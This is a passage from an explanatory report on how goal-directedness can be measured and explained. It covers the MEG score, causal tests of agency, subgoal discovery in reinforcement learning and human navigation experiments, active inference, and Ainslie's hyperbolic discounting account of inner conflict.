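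$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

π is the real mouse's behaviour, U is the utility function, and Π<sub>U</sub> is the family of imaginary seekers; π′ is one of them. D is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the decision depends on (here, where the cheese is), and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the real mouse does.

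The seeker that best predicts this mouse also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

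A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The paper accepts this result because it aims to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's behaviour is related to the cheese's location by accident, though it notes that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead. A thermostat that always switches the boiler correctly, in a room that is cold half the time, would score the same as the perfect mouse because it too makes one perfect choice between two options.

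This definition isn't circular, because the utility function is part of the measurer's calculation and doesn't have to be found inside the mouse. But Taylor's and Scheffler's objections still apply. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the cheese is taken out of the maze, searching for it looks the same as wandering about. Even a mouse that is searching as hard as it can then scores 0 for seeking cheese, since nothing it does can get it any.

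Scheffler's objection is more serious, as one of the paper's own experiments shows. A simulated agent had to cross a 4-by-10 grid from one corner to another while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it off course. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When the goal was to reach any of four squares, the best policy scored only 18.9, because more ways of behaving would have reached one of them.

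They also searched for the utility function that made the behaviour look most goal-directed. In the version with four goal squares, this raised the score to about 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so the goal of reaching the nearest squares predicted its route better than the goal they had used to calculate the policy.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect one thing only by affecting another, it scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the intermediate thing as towards the final one, provided that we allow any utility function over either. If a mouse can get cheese only by standing in the right place, it will never score higher for cheese than for standing there.

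A goal explains nothing if it is simply to perform the actions the system performs. As the paper notes, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for this goal, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. McGregor and colleagues prove something similar in a different framework, with the details in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They show that, given how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, there is always at least one combination of goals and beliefs that makes its behaviour the best possible. If the system is deterministic, some combination makes its behaviour the only best one, since we can credit it with believing that it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. Such explanations are circular in the same way as Molière's sleeping powder, and the theorem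 shows that one can be constructed for any system.

We can't infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour without also assuming something about its goals, and even a sensible goal can be paired with strange beliefs. Suppose a man has to get one warning through to a friend, and leaves a voicemail that has probably recorded properly, though he can't check. Anything more he does will matter only if the voicemail failed, so he should do whatever would work in that case. Someone who judged only by his behaviour could attribute to him the belief that it had failed. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always attribute beliefs to an ideally rational system in this way, updating them as if the system had not yet succeeded.

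### What if the cheese moved?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. On this account, a stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to stop the water, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit does count as an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

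In their main example, a mouse on ice can head left or right. It ends up on the side it headed for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it heads right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% if it heads left. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out, the mouse should start heading left. It should also do this if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. If both change, it should keep heading right. A mouse that only had a habit of turning right would head right in all three cases, and so get the first two wrong.

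The same method helps with Scheffler's objection. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or only about the cheese, the experimenters can give it the cheese equally often wherever it stands. If it then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. MEG could not separate these two goals, because it measures only how the mouse behaves in the existing situation.

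Suppose the food in a corridor moves away when an animal approaches and comes nearer when it backs off. The animal passes a test for goal-directed behaviour if it learns to back off, and fails if it keeps trotting after the food, even though this would have fed it in an ordinary corridor. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson made a similar distinction, denying that approaching food is enough to show that an animal acts intentionally.

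The thermostat fails this test of agency because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training stops and the program no longer changes, it fails the test, but the training process passes. They consider this an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness. It may well be, but it explains how the thermostat's goal works only by referring to the engineer.

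The definition doesn't use a synonym for "goal", but it requires the mouse to be "aware" of the changes to the ice, which may make it circular. Learning over repeated trials can explain this awareness, which removes most of the worry. A more important limit is that the proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that any agents present maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever has the highest average value by their own utility function. The proof therefore shows that the method will recognise ideal agents, but gives less reason to think it will recognise agents that choose imperfectly.

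### Does the goal belong to the mouse or to the observer?

A mouse's MEG score depends on which goals and options the measurer considers, so the measure seems to relocate the goal from the mouse to the measurer. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well somebody's model fits a system. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would settle for cream cheese, and whether it just wants to stop being hungry. They doubt that a measure can distinguish these goals unless somebody first defines them precisely.

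When a second mouse is added, each mouse has to take account of what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing when it walks away from the cheese. Existing methods can look for strategies that are best responses to each other, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it hard in practice to measure the goals of subagents, which would be constantly reacting to each other.

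Abel and colleagues argue more generally that we can decide whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices, and that this holds for each of the four conditions of agency. We have to choose whether a stick is part of the person using it. We have to choose which causes to include in our model before we can tell where an action comes from. We have to choose which goals count, because otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. We also have to choose what counts as adapting. A fixed rule for what to do in each situation is adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

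The causal test has the same problem. Kenton and colleagues accept that its results depend on which variables the model includes. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, the same mouse counts as an agent if the model has separate variables for how the mouse decides and how the ice works, but not if the model leaves them out.

But something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed is different measured from the platform and from another train, but once we have chosen where to measure from, we can't choose the answer. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame itself arbitrary, but their examples don't establish that. They present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. We could draw a mouse's boundary to exclude its back legs, but we would then predict its movements badly. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames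 by how well they help us to predict or explain.

Dennett defended something like this in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, keep returning to the same shape a little further along a diagonal. We could work out where a glider will be in a thousand steps by calculating every cell at every step, but somebody who has noticed how gliders move can do it in seconds, as long as nothing gets in the way. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every point, whether or not anybody has found it.

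Requiring a goal to be shorter to state than the behaviour it explains also rules out goals that explain nothing. "The mouse is after cheese" is much shorter than a list of every turn it takes in every maze. If we say instead that the mouse wants to take exactly the turns it takes, we still have to list them, so we save nothing. McGregor and colleagues say their framework does not yet have a way to prefer one interpretation to another, and a measure of economy might be part of what it lacks.

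Dennett recognised that his reply leaves some questions open. Two descriptions may be about equally economical but make different mistakes, and he thought there might then be no fact about which is right. If everything yellow that the mouse ever meets is cheese, there may be no fact about whether it wants cheese or yellow things. Even if the mouse's goal is a real pattern, we still have to look at the mouse's parts to explain it.

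### Five tests for a decomposition

None of these papers lists the conditions a decomposition must meet to explain a goal. The following list is this report's own synthesis, based on how the definitions go wrong and on the regress argument.

1. A theorist can describe the parts without mentioning the goal that they are supposed to explain.
2. Each part can do less than the whole.
3. The theorist states the rule by which the parts together produce what the whole does.
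4. Evidence, and not the theorist's choice, fixes how the whole divides into parts.
5. The division lets us predict something that we could not predict from the undivided description.

An old-fashioned thermostat passes all five. A strip made of two metals bends as it cools, until it touches a contact and completes a circuit that starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. We can describe each part without mentioning a warm room, and none of them could keep a room warm alone. The wiring gives the rule for how they combine, and we can open the thermostat to check that the parts are there. We can also predict that a lamp placed just under the thermostat will leave the rest of the room cold, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. This explains how the thermostat controls the temperature, whether or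 not we call that a goal.

The woman's coffee-seeking part fails as an explanation because our only description of it mentions the goal. In the case of the firm whose executives bargained their way to a plan that none of them had proposed, we can describe what each executive wanted without mentioning the plan. We also know the rules by which they bargained, the minutes might show who held which position, and we could predict how the plan would change if the head of finance resigned. Dividing the firm into its executives fails to explain goal-directedness only because each executive is at least as capable of having goals as the firm is.

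The requirement that the parts do less is the most disputed. Figdor rejects it, and Sober would keep it only for explaining what an ability is. Sober seems right, since a decomposition that fails only this requirement may still explain a particular goal well, as with the firm.

The first test rules out only the goal we are trying to explain, so an account can pass it and still mention other purposes. Margolis would doubt that anybody can fully describe the parts without purposes, since even a "comparator" seems to be for comparing. An explanation of the mouse's search for cheese may mention comparing smells, provided that somebody can later explain the comparing. But if it relies on a part that keeps the mouse on course for the cheese, it has explained nothing yet, because it assumes the goal it was meant to explain.

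Hardly anyone objects in principle to stating how the parts combine, but theorists often just list the parts and say that they "interact", which is compatible with almost any behaviour. If true emergence is incomprehensible, as Nizami suggests it might be, nobody could state how the parts combine in the cases that matter most.

Abel and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard, and Searle would all dispute that evidence can determine the division. Searle thinks that what a circuit computes depends on who is interpreting it. The test has to allow that they are right about one thing, which is that a theorist may choose which variables to study. But once she has chosen, it must be possible for her to be wrong. If she claims that one part of the mouse's brain compares smells and another controls turning, then damage to the first should leave the mouse able to turn. If she would have counted any result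 as support for her claim, the division is only a way of describing the brain.

Looking inside a system doesn't automatically provide such evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. This is weak evidence about larger systems, since the networks only sorted points into groups and the program saw only their raw numbers. It does show that someone can have every number inside a system and still not know how to divide it up.

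Finally, some theorists may think that a decomposition need not predict anything new. McGregor and colleagues treat descriptions of a system's machinery and descriptions of its goals and beliefs as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, which can be compatible. That is reasonable when both fit all the behaviour we have seen. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal that predicts a system's behaviour well in familiar situations may fail to do so in new ones, and suggest that knowing how the system works inside could help in those cases. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out how a system processes information, which they think is important for explaining its delays and errors.

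A theorist who divides an agent into parts needs predictions that depend on the division. Suppose she says that a mouse finds cheese by comparing the smell in its two nostrils and turning towards the side where it is stronger. She can predict that a mouse with a blocked left nostril will keep turning right, even when the cheese is on its left. A rival who says that the mouse has a hungry part and a timid part needs the same kind of prediction, such as that a drug will make the mouse bolder around cats without making it eat more when there are none.

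## Do hierarchies of control explain where people's subgoals come from?

Hierarchies of control, in which each level sets a target for the one below, can explain quite well why a person with a given goal pursues one subgoal rather than another. They are much less able to explain the goal at the top, which usually comes from an experimenter, a programmer or evolution.

### Reaching for a cup

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that behaviour consists of nested feedback loops. A man hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood, hammers if it isn't, and repeats this until it is. The hammering contains smaller loops for lifting the hammer and bringing it down. William Powers developed the idea in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He held that each loop controls something the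 system perceives, and that higher loops act by setting the targets of lower ones.

Suppose the woman from the coffee example has reached the kitchen, and her hand is 30 centimetres from her cup. Three control loops could move her hand to the cup.

- The top loop compares the distance she sees between hand and cup with a target of zero. Its output is a target for the arm, say an elbow angle of 140 degrees.
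- The middle loop senses that the elbow is at 90 degrees. Its output is a target length for the muscles around the elbow.
- The bottom loop senses how long those muscles are and tightens or relaxes them until they reach the target length.

The bottom loop would work the same way if she were reaching for a light switch instead of a cup. The division also predicts how she will cope with interference. If her sleeve catches on a drawer handle, the muscle loop should pull harder almost at once, before she notices anything. If her son slides the cup along the counter, only the top loop registers a change, so she can't correct her reach until she sees that the cup has moved.

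There is some direct evidence for levels of control in movements like these. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* compares two models of how people make a series of reaching movements, which differ only in whether the planning is hierarchical. The model without a hierarchy cannot explain many of the paths that people's hands took.

But what sets the highest target? We could add a loop above the three that keeps the woman's restlessness low by sending her for coffee, but then something must set the target for restlessness. Powers proposed that we inherit targets for some basic bodily variables. When one of these variables drifts too far from its target, a separate process starts altering the hierarchy more or less at random, and stops when the variable recovers. If coffee relieved the woman's restlessness, she would keep whatever loops had led her to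 it.

This ends the regress, because evolution can explain the inherited targets without anyone having set them. But it explains very little about subgoals, since many different hierarchies would have got her the coffee.

### A doorway between two rooms

Researchers in reinforcement learning can describe subgoals precisely using options, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a course of action that a program can choose as if it were a single move. It has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy that gives the move to make in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. For example, the option "go to the doorway" might start from any square in a room, give a direction to step from each square, and stop at the doorway, where the program chooses again.

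Suppose two rooms of 25 squares each share a single doorway. A program that learned a separate route from each square in the left room to each square in the right one would have to learn 625 routes. But every route goes through the doorway, so a program that treats the doorway as a subgoal needs to learn only 25 routes to it and 25 from it.

Not every subgoal speeds up learning. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated programs learning to cross a grid divided into rooms. A program with options for reaching the doorways found the shortest route much sooner than a program without options. One with options for reaching the corners took much longer than the program without options.

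These simulations show why doorways make good subgoals, but they don't explain how a learner comes to have them, because the researchers wrote the options themselves. If a program goes to the doorway because a programmer gave it the option "go to the doorway", its subgoal is still unexplained, just as the coffee-seeking part left the coffee-seeking unexplained. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, a review of the field, calls setting the subgoals a major challenge. In one approach it describes, the learner records which places turn up often on the way to its final goals.

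### Deriving the subgoals

Solway and colleagues worked out which subgoals a learner ought to have if it will face many tasks in the same surroundings, in an unpredictable order. They concluded that the best ones leave it the least to discover by trial and error. To measure this, we can count the alternatives at each choice the learner has to get right:

$$\text{bits to discover}=\sum_i \log_2 c_i$$

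Here c<sub>i</sub> is the number of alternatives at choice i, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a learner has ten errands that all begin at the same desk and leave by the same doorway, four steps away, with three possible moves at each step. Without options, it has to get four choices right for each errand, which makes 40 choices among three moves, or about 63 bits. If it has an option for reaching the doorway, it needs to get those four choices right only once. After that it makes one choice per errand, among three moves and the option, which brings the total to about 26 bits. But a bad subgoal can be worse than none. An option for reaching a corner that isn't on the way would raise the total to 80 bits, because the learner would still have 40 choices to make, each now among four alternatives.

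The method selects doorways even though its definition doesn't refer to them. It also selects the division that gives the shortest description of all the routes, so it fits Dennett's standard for a real pattern.

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people find these divisions. Forty people learned the layout of an imaginary town of ten places, without seeing a map, by practising which three places were next to each one. Each then chose where to put a bus stop that would save them steps on later deliveries. Two neighbouring places formed the only link between the halves of the town, and people made one of these their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other places, after adjusting for chance.

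The question about the bus stop might have made people look for such a place, so later experiments left it out. In one, ten people had to pick out the places on the shortest route between two others, in any order, and they tended to start with the bottleneck. In another, 21 people judged whether a place was on the shortest route, and they answered faster when it was the bottleneck. In a third, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. When two solutions were equally short, 17 of them mostly chose the one that crossed fewer boundaries between the regions the theory picked out, and seven mostly chose the other.

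However, almost any sensible theory would pick the bottleneck in such a town. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) showed that people form subgoals even where the layout gives them no reason to. In their model, people assume that the world comes in clusters, and they infer these clusters from the connections between places, the journeys they make and where they find rewards. They then plan from cluster to cluster and fill in the details as they go. With a billion places and nine levels, a planner that works this way has to keep track of about 19 items at a time instead of a billion.

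In the first experiment, 87 people learned an imaginary subway whose ten stations formed a loop. Many of their practice journeys ran from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, which should have made them group the stations on each journey together. They then had to travel from 6 to 1. Both routes were equally long, but the route through station 5 crossed one boundary between groups and the route through 7 crossed two. Fifty-eight people set off towards 5.

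The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through station 7 shorter. Of 78 people with similar training, 53 still set off on the longer route. People who had practised only random journeys didn't show this preference. In a third experiment, with 127 people, the preferred direction reversed when the practice journeys changed partway through.

Tomov and colleagues say that the model in "Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy" cannot explain these results because it assumes a fixed set of tasks. This seems a little unfair, because Solway and colleagues used every shortest route in the town for simplicity and say their method works for any set of tasks, so one could presumably apply it to the practice journeys. In other experiments, which separate the theories better, people also used rewards to form clusters and expected places in the same cluster to have similar rewards. Tomov and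 colleagues acknowledge that rewards should be irrelevant if clusters are only for planning routes. People's subgoals may therefore depend partly on a guess about how the world is organised.

### The price of thinking ahead

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put the cost of planning directly into the theory. The value of heading from a place s to a subgoal z is

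$$R(s,z)=\sum_{\pi,t}P(\pi,t\mid s,z)\,\bigl[-|\pi|-t\bigr]$$

where π is a route that the planner might find, |π| is its length, and t is the time spent finding it. The value of a whole journey is the sum over its stages. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average value over all the journeys somebody might have to make.

Their example is a walk from work to the post office, with a familiar café roughly on the way. Suppose the direct route is 10 steps long but takes 15 units of thought to find, so its value is −25. Going by the café takes 12 steps but only 5 units of thought, so its value is −17. The café is therefore worth having as a subgoal.

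Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. A subgoal halfway to the destination shortens a systematic search but lengthens a random one, because a random search might otherwise reach the destination without passing through the subgoal.

Correa and colleagues tested this with 30 small networks, chosen at random from 1,676 so that they wouldn't all have one obvious bottleneck. They analysed the answers of 806 people, after excluding 146 who had navigated inefficiently. Each person practised finding routes through one network, then said which places they would visit along the way, which they would set as subgoals, and where they would like to be able to teleport.

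A simple rule of thumb was more accurate than any of the theories that derive subgoals from a principle. It scores each place by its betweenness centrality, which is how often the place lies on the shortest routes between other places. The most accurate of the theories was a version of the researchers' own, which assumes that people search a few steps ahead, then start again and search further. This takes time but little memory. The models from the two earlier papers were less accurate, and a version of the researchers' theory that assumes random search was the least accurate.

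Correa and colleagues suggest that people use centrality as an easier substitute for working out how much computation planning would take, since the two usually favour the same places. That is plausible, but people might favour central places for reasons unrelated to the computation planning takes. Calculating exact centrality also takes a lot of computation, because it requires knowing all the shortest routes. The experimenters had added extra short trips to even out the visits, and the number of visits predicted the answers less well, so people were not simply naming the places they had visited most.

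The experiment relied heavily on people's reports of their subgoals, and the instructions had told them that setting subgoals might help. When people had earlier taken one of several equally short routes, their route included the subgoal they later named 75% of the time, compared with the 70% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The difference is statistically reliable but small, so many of the reported subgoals may have had little effect on the routes people took.

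Two later studies help with some of these problems. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, asked how a learner could come to favour central places without calculating anything about them. They trained small neural networks to produce shortest routes, including routes through the 30 layouts from the human experiment. When several routes were equally short, the networks tended to produce the one with more central places, even though each route had appeared equally often in training. Networks trained on random walks didn't acquire this preference, so a learner apparently has to practise getting to places efficiently as well as know its way around.

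This removes the need for a hidden calculation, but it may not explain people's subgoals. One type of network could fill in the places on a route in any order, and the places it filled in first were not the ones people choose as subgoals. The networks' preference for central places was also strongest early in training, then weakened. Li and McClelland expect people's preference to weaken too as they get to know a place well, but nobody seems to have tested this yet.

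In the other study, *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people instead of asking them about their subgoals. The participants had 15 seconds to study a map before steering a virtual boat through it. Their gaze made large jumps at first, then smaller ones, and moved back towards the starting point over time. Gordon and colleagues had expected people searching without subgoals to work forwards from the start.

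The best predictor of where people looked was how much blocking each spot would lengthen journeys across the whole map. The result favours bottlenecks only slightly, since this measure scored 16.5 (lower scores mean a closer match) and a measure based on shortest routes and the goals visible from them scored 17.5. Another bottleneck measure, which considered only journeys from the starting point, did much worse, at 23.8.

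*Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) applies the idea to reading rather than navigation. It models a reader who chooses a region of the text, then a word, then letters, and reports that this hierarchy was crucial to the model's ability to adapt as people do. But the simulated reader already has the task of understanding the text, much as the people in the other experiments already had a destination.

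### Removing the executive

Outside an experiment, something has to keep a person on one task when she is tempted to switch to another. Psychologists used to attribute this control to an executive, the "little man" Newell complained about. Two influential theories tried to replace the executive with simpler parts.

In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (2001), Matthew Botvinick and colleagues asked how the brain determines when to concentrate harder. Suppose the word RED is printed in green and someone has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that "red" competes with "green". In their theory, a monitor multiplies the strengths of the two competing responses. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give a product of only 0.09, while two strengths of 0.5 give 0.25. A high product strengthens attention to the ink on the next trial. This explains why people cope better with a mismatched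 word right after another one.

The monitor only multiplies, with no understanding of colours or instructions, so the theory doesn't need someone inside the student to notice that she is struggling. But the model already contains a unit that stands for the task of naming colours, and the monitor can only increase that unit's activity. The theory therefore explains how hard she tries at the task, but not why she is doing it.

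Thomas Hazy, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly went further in *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006), where they wanted to explain how the brain decides what to keep in mind. In one of their tasks, a participant watches a stream of digits and letters. If the most recent digit was a 1, she must respond when an X follows an A. If it was a 2, she must respond when a Y follows a B. She must therefore remember the digit while repeatedly replacing the letters she has in mind.

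In their model, the prefrontal cortex stores the items, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, open and close gates that let new items in. At first, the gates open more or less at random. When a correct response earns a reward, a signal modelled on dopamine strengthens the gate openings that led to it. The model gradually learns to keep the digit and update the letters, so it acquires a small hierarchy that nobody programmed into it.

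This is real progress, because the gates now handle a choice previously left to the executive. But what they learn to keep depends on which responses the programmer rewards. If she rewarded the opposite responses, the same mechanism would learn to produce those instead. An animal's rewards would have to come from somewhere else, presumably its needs and evolutionary history.

### Goals as predictions that won't budge

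Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, tries to do without a separate source of reward. Its proponents say that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and works to reduce its errors by changing either the prediction or the world. Kulveit explains the theory in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, again using the example of reaching for a cup. His brain predicts that he will soon be holding the cup, works out roughly where his arm would then have to be, and fills in the details down to individual muscle fibres. The muscles then make the prediction true. He says the theory's account of perception is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but its account of action is less widely accepted.

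Without some addition, such a system would only try to make its surroundings predictable, which critics have pointed out it could do by sitting in a dark room. The usual solution is to make some predictions too rigid to revise. Suppose a woman's brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and her senses indicate 35. If her brain gave both equal weight, its estimate would be 36. If it gave the prediction 99 times as much weight, its estimate would be 36.98. Revising the estimate would then leave almost all of the mismatch with her senses, so she would have to warm herself up to remove it.

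According to Kulveit, evolution fixed a few predictions like this by connecting the brain to older systems that already controlled the body's chemistry, and we learn the rest. Somebody who has often been cold comes to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this expectation makes her pick one up on the way out. Kulveit thinks people want such different things largely because they have had different experiences, since DNA can't hold enough information to specify a career.

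The alignment researcher Mateusz Bagiński points out that if every prediction too rigid to revise is a goal, then addictions and biases are goals too. Counting addictions as goals may not be much of a problem, since a smoker who finds the corner shop closed will walk to the petrol station, which is goal-directed behaviour even if he wishes he could stop. Biases are harder to accept as goals. Suppose a man is so convinced that people dislike him that he is cold to everyone, and they come to dislike him. His actions have made his rigid prediction come true, but it would be odd to say that being disliked was his goal. If coldness started to make him popular, he probably wouldn't switch to being warm. The theory could use a test like Kenton and colleagues' to exclude this case, but then rigidity would no longer be enough to make a prediction a goal.

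Another objection is that active inference only moves goals into prior beliefs. Filan asks why a woman who predicts seeing a cup doesn't just look at a picture of one. A defender can reply that she also predicts the feel of the cup in her hand and, if necessary, the taste of the coffee. But a theorist who keeps adding to the prediction until it matches what the woman wants is deriving the prediction from her goal. The objection is weaker for body temperature, because physiologists can find out what temperature the body maintains without asking what anybody wants.

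### Applying the five tests

Hand-written options fail the first of the five tests, because "go to the doorway" mentions the subgoal it is supposed to explain. The theories that derive subgoals pass, because we can calculate how long a search takes without knowing which places people use as subgoals. In these theories, the parts also do less than the whole, since a routine that finds a route between two places doesn't choose the places. The equations state how the levels combine. The theories also make new predictions. If we knew only that people wanted to take the quickest route to station 1, we wouldn't have predicted that most of them would set off the longer way.

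These theories are less successful at showing that evidence determines how a task is divided into subgoals. In a town with an obvious bottleneck, they all predict nearly the same places as subgoals. In less obvious layouts, the best predictor is how central a place is in the network, which we can calculate without assuming that people plan in levels. An experiment could test whether people choose subgoals to reduce planning effort or simply prefer central places. It would change how people search, perhaps by making them remember a string of digits while they plan. Their subgoals in the same network should change if they are reducing planning effort, but stay much the same if they simply prefer central places. Correa and colleagues say that future studies need to identify how people search.

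If the goal to be explained is the destination itself, the same theories fail the first test, because the researcher has to supply the destination before she can calculate anything. Conflict monitoring and learned gating have simple parts, but they also need the researcher to supply a task or a reward.

Powers and the proponents of active inference do try to explain the highest goals, and for body temperature they may well succeed. We can describe the sensors, shivering and sweating without mentioning a desire to be warm, and predict what will happen if one of them fails. To explain the woman's coffee, they would need to show how inherited bodily targets and her particular history produced an expectation of coffee rather than tea, and why that expectation persists when the jar is empty. Kulveit's story about the sweater sketches how this might happen, but we can't yet use it to predict which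 expectations the woman will act on and which she will give up.

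## Does inner conflict show that an agent is made of subagents?

A hierarchy of control has one goal at the top, but people often seem to have several that conflict. A smoker throws away his cigarettes at night and buys more in the morning. An agent can change its preferences like this without having any selves inside it, though the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1980 that people sometimes behave "as if they had two selves", one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco.

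### Fifty now or a hundred later

The psychiatrist George Ainslie traces such reversals to the way rewards lose value with delay. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses this formula, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting:

$$\text{value}=\frac{\text{amount}}{1+k\times\text{delay}}$$

Here k measures impatience. Suppose a man's k is 1, with delay measured in days, and he can have either 50 dollars or, five days later, 100 dollars. Ten days before the 50 dollars are due, they are worth 50/11 to him, or about 4.5, and the 100 dollars are worth 100/16, or 6.25, so he intends to wait for the larger sum. When he can have the 50 dollars at once, they are worth 50 to him and the 100 dollars are worth only 100/6, or about 16.7, so he takes the smaller sum. His preference switches when the smaller sum is four days away.

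Economists have traditionally assumed that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. The ratio between the values of two rewards then stays the same as time passes, so a person's preference between them never changes.

The formula also explains why people restrict their own future choices. Ten days beforehand, the man would give up the chance to take the 50 dollars, because he can foresee that he will take it. Pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a little food now and more food later. A single curve predicts this behaviour, even though it looks like one self outwitting another.

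In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided a person into a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer on whom the planner has to rely. Later brain-imaging studies seemed to find a similar division, with areas that we share with other animals responding only to imminent rewards, and areas of the prefrontal cortex responding to rewards at any delay. If that is right, theorists can identify the parts from evidence instead of choosing them. Ainslie doubts that the excitement of an imminent reward is the main cause of reversals of preference, because they also happen when nothing is imminent. People who chose $50 after one year over $100 after three often switched to the $100 when both payments were three years further off. Procrastination also involves such reversals, without much excitement.

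Yet Ainslie himself describes people as composite agents. In *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2001) compares a person to a population of bargaining agents and rejects the comparison with a hierarchy of command. Each bargainer is something like an interest, not an organ in the brain, and consists of whatever the person does to get a certain kind of reward, such as being drunk tonight or being healthy all week. The formula already explains the reversal, so the bargaining has to explain something else, and Ainslie uses it to explain how people resist temptation.

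His explanation starts from another consequence of the formula. Suppose the 50 dollars are two days away and the 100 dollars seven days away. The man will choose the 50 dollars, which are worth 16.7 to him against 12.5. Now suppose he must decide this choice and four more like it together, at intervals of ten days. The five smaller sums are worth 25.4 in total and the five larger ones 26.3, so he will choose to wait every time. Under this formula, the values of distant rewards fall slowly, so the later rewards still add noticeably to the totals. If rewards lost a constant fraction of their value each day, bundling the choices would multiply the values of both options by the same number and leave his preference unchanged.

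Experiments support this prediction. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices, several days apart, between smaller and larger sums of money. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start, and the same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats, too, waited more often for the larger amount of sugar water when one choice determined the reward for the next three trials.

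But outside an experiment, nobody forces a drinker to settle all his Saturdays at once, so he can always drink tonight and plan to be sober from next week. Ainslie thinks he can bundle the choices himself by treating tonight as a test case. If he drinks tonight, he will expect to drink on later Saturdays too, and without the prospect of staying sober he has little reason to abstain now. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates only as long as it expects cooperation to continue. Here the players are the man's successive states of mind. A later state can't punish an earlier one for drinking, but after a lapse the man may no longer expect to keep to his plan.

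The rat experiments support the formula but not the bargaining, since rats presumably don't regard one trial as a precedent for others. The evidence for bargaining is more indirect. Ainslie points out that most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, but only five percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. He attributes the difference to the clear line between some tobacco and none, which dieters lack because they have to eat something. That may be part of the explanation, though hunger is also harder to resist than a craving for nicotine. He says that thought experiments are among the best ways to show that people use their choices as test cases, and he admits in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012) that his hypothesis goes beyond "both documented fact and common sense".

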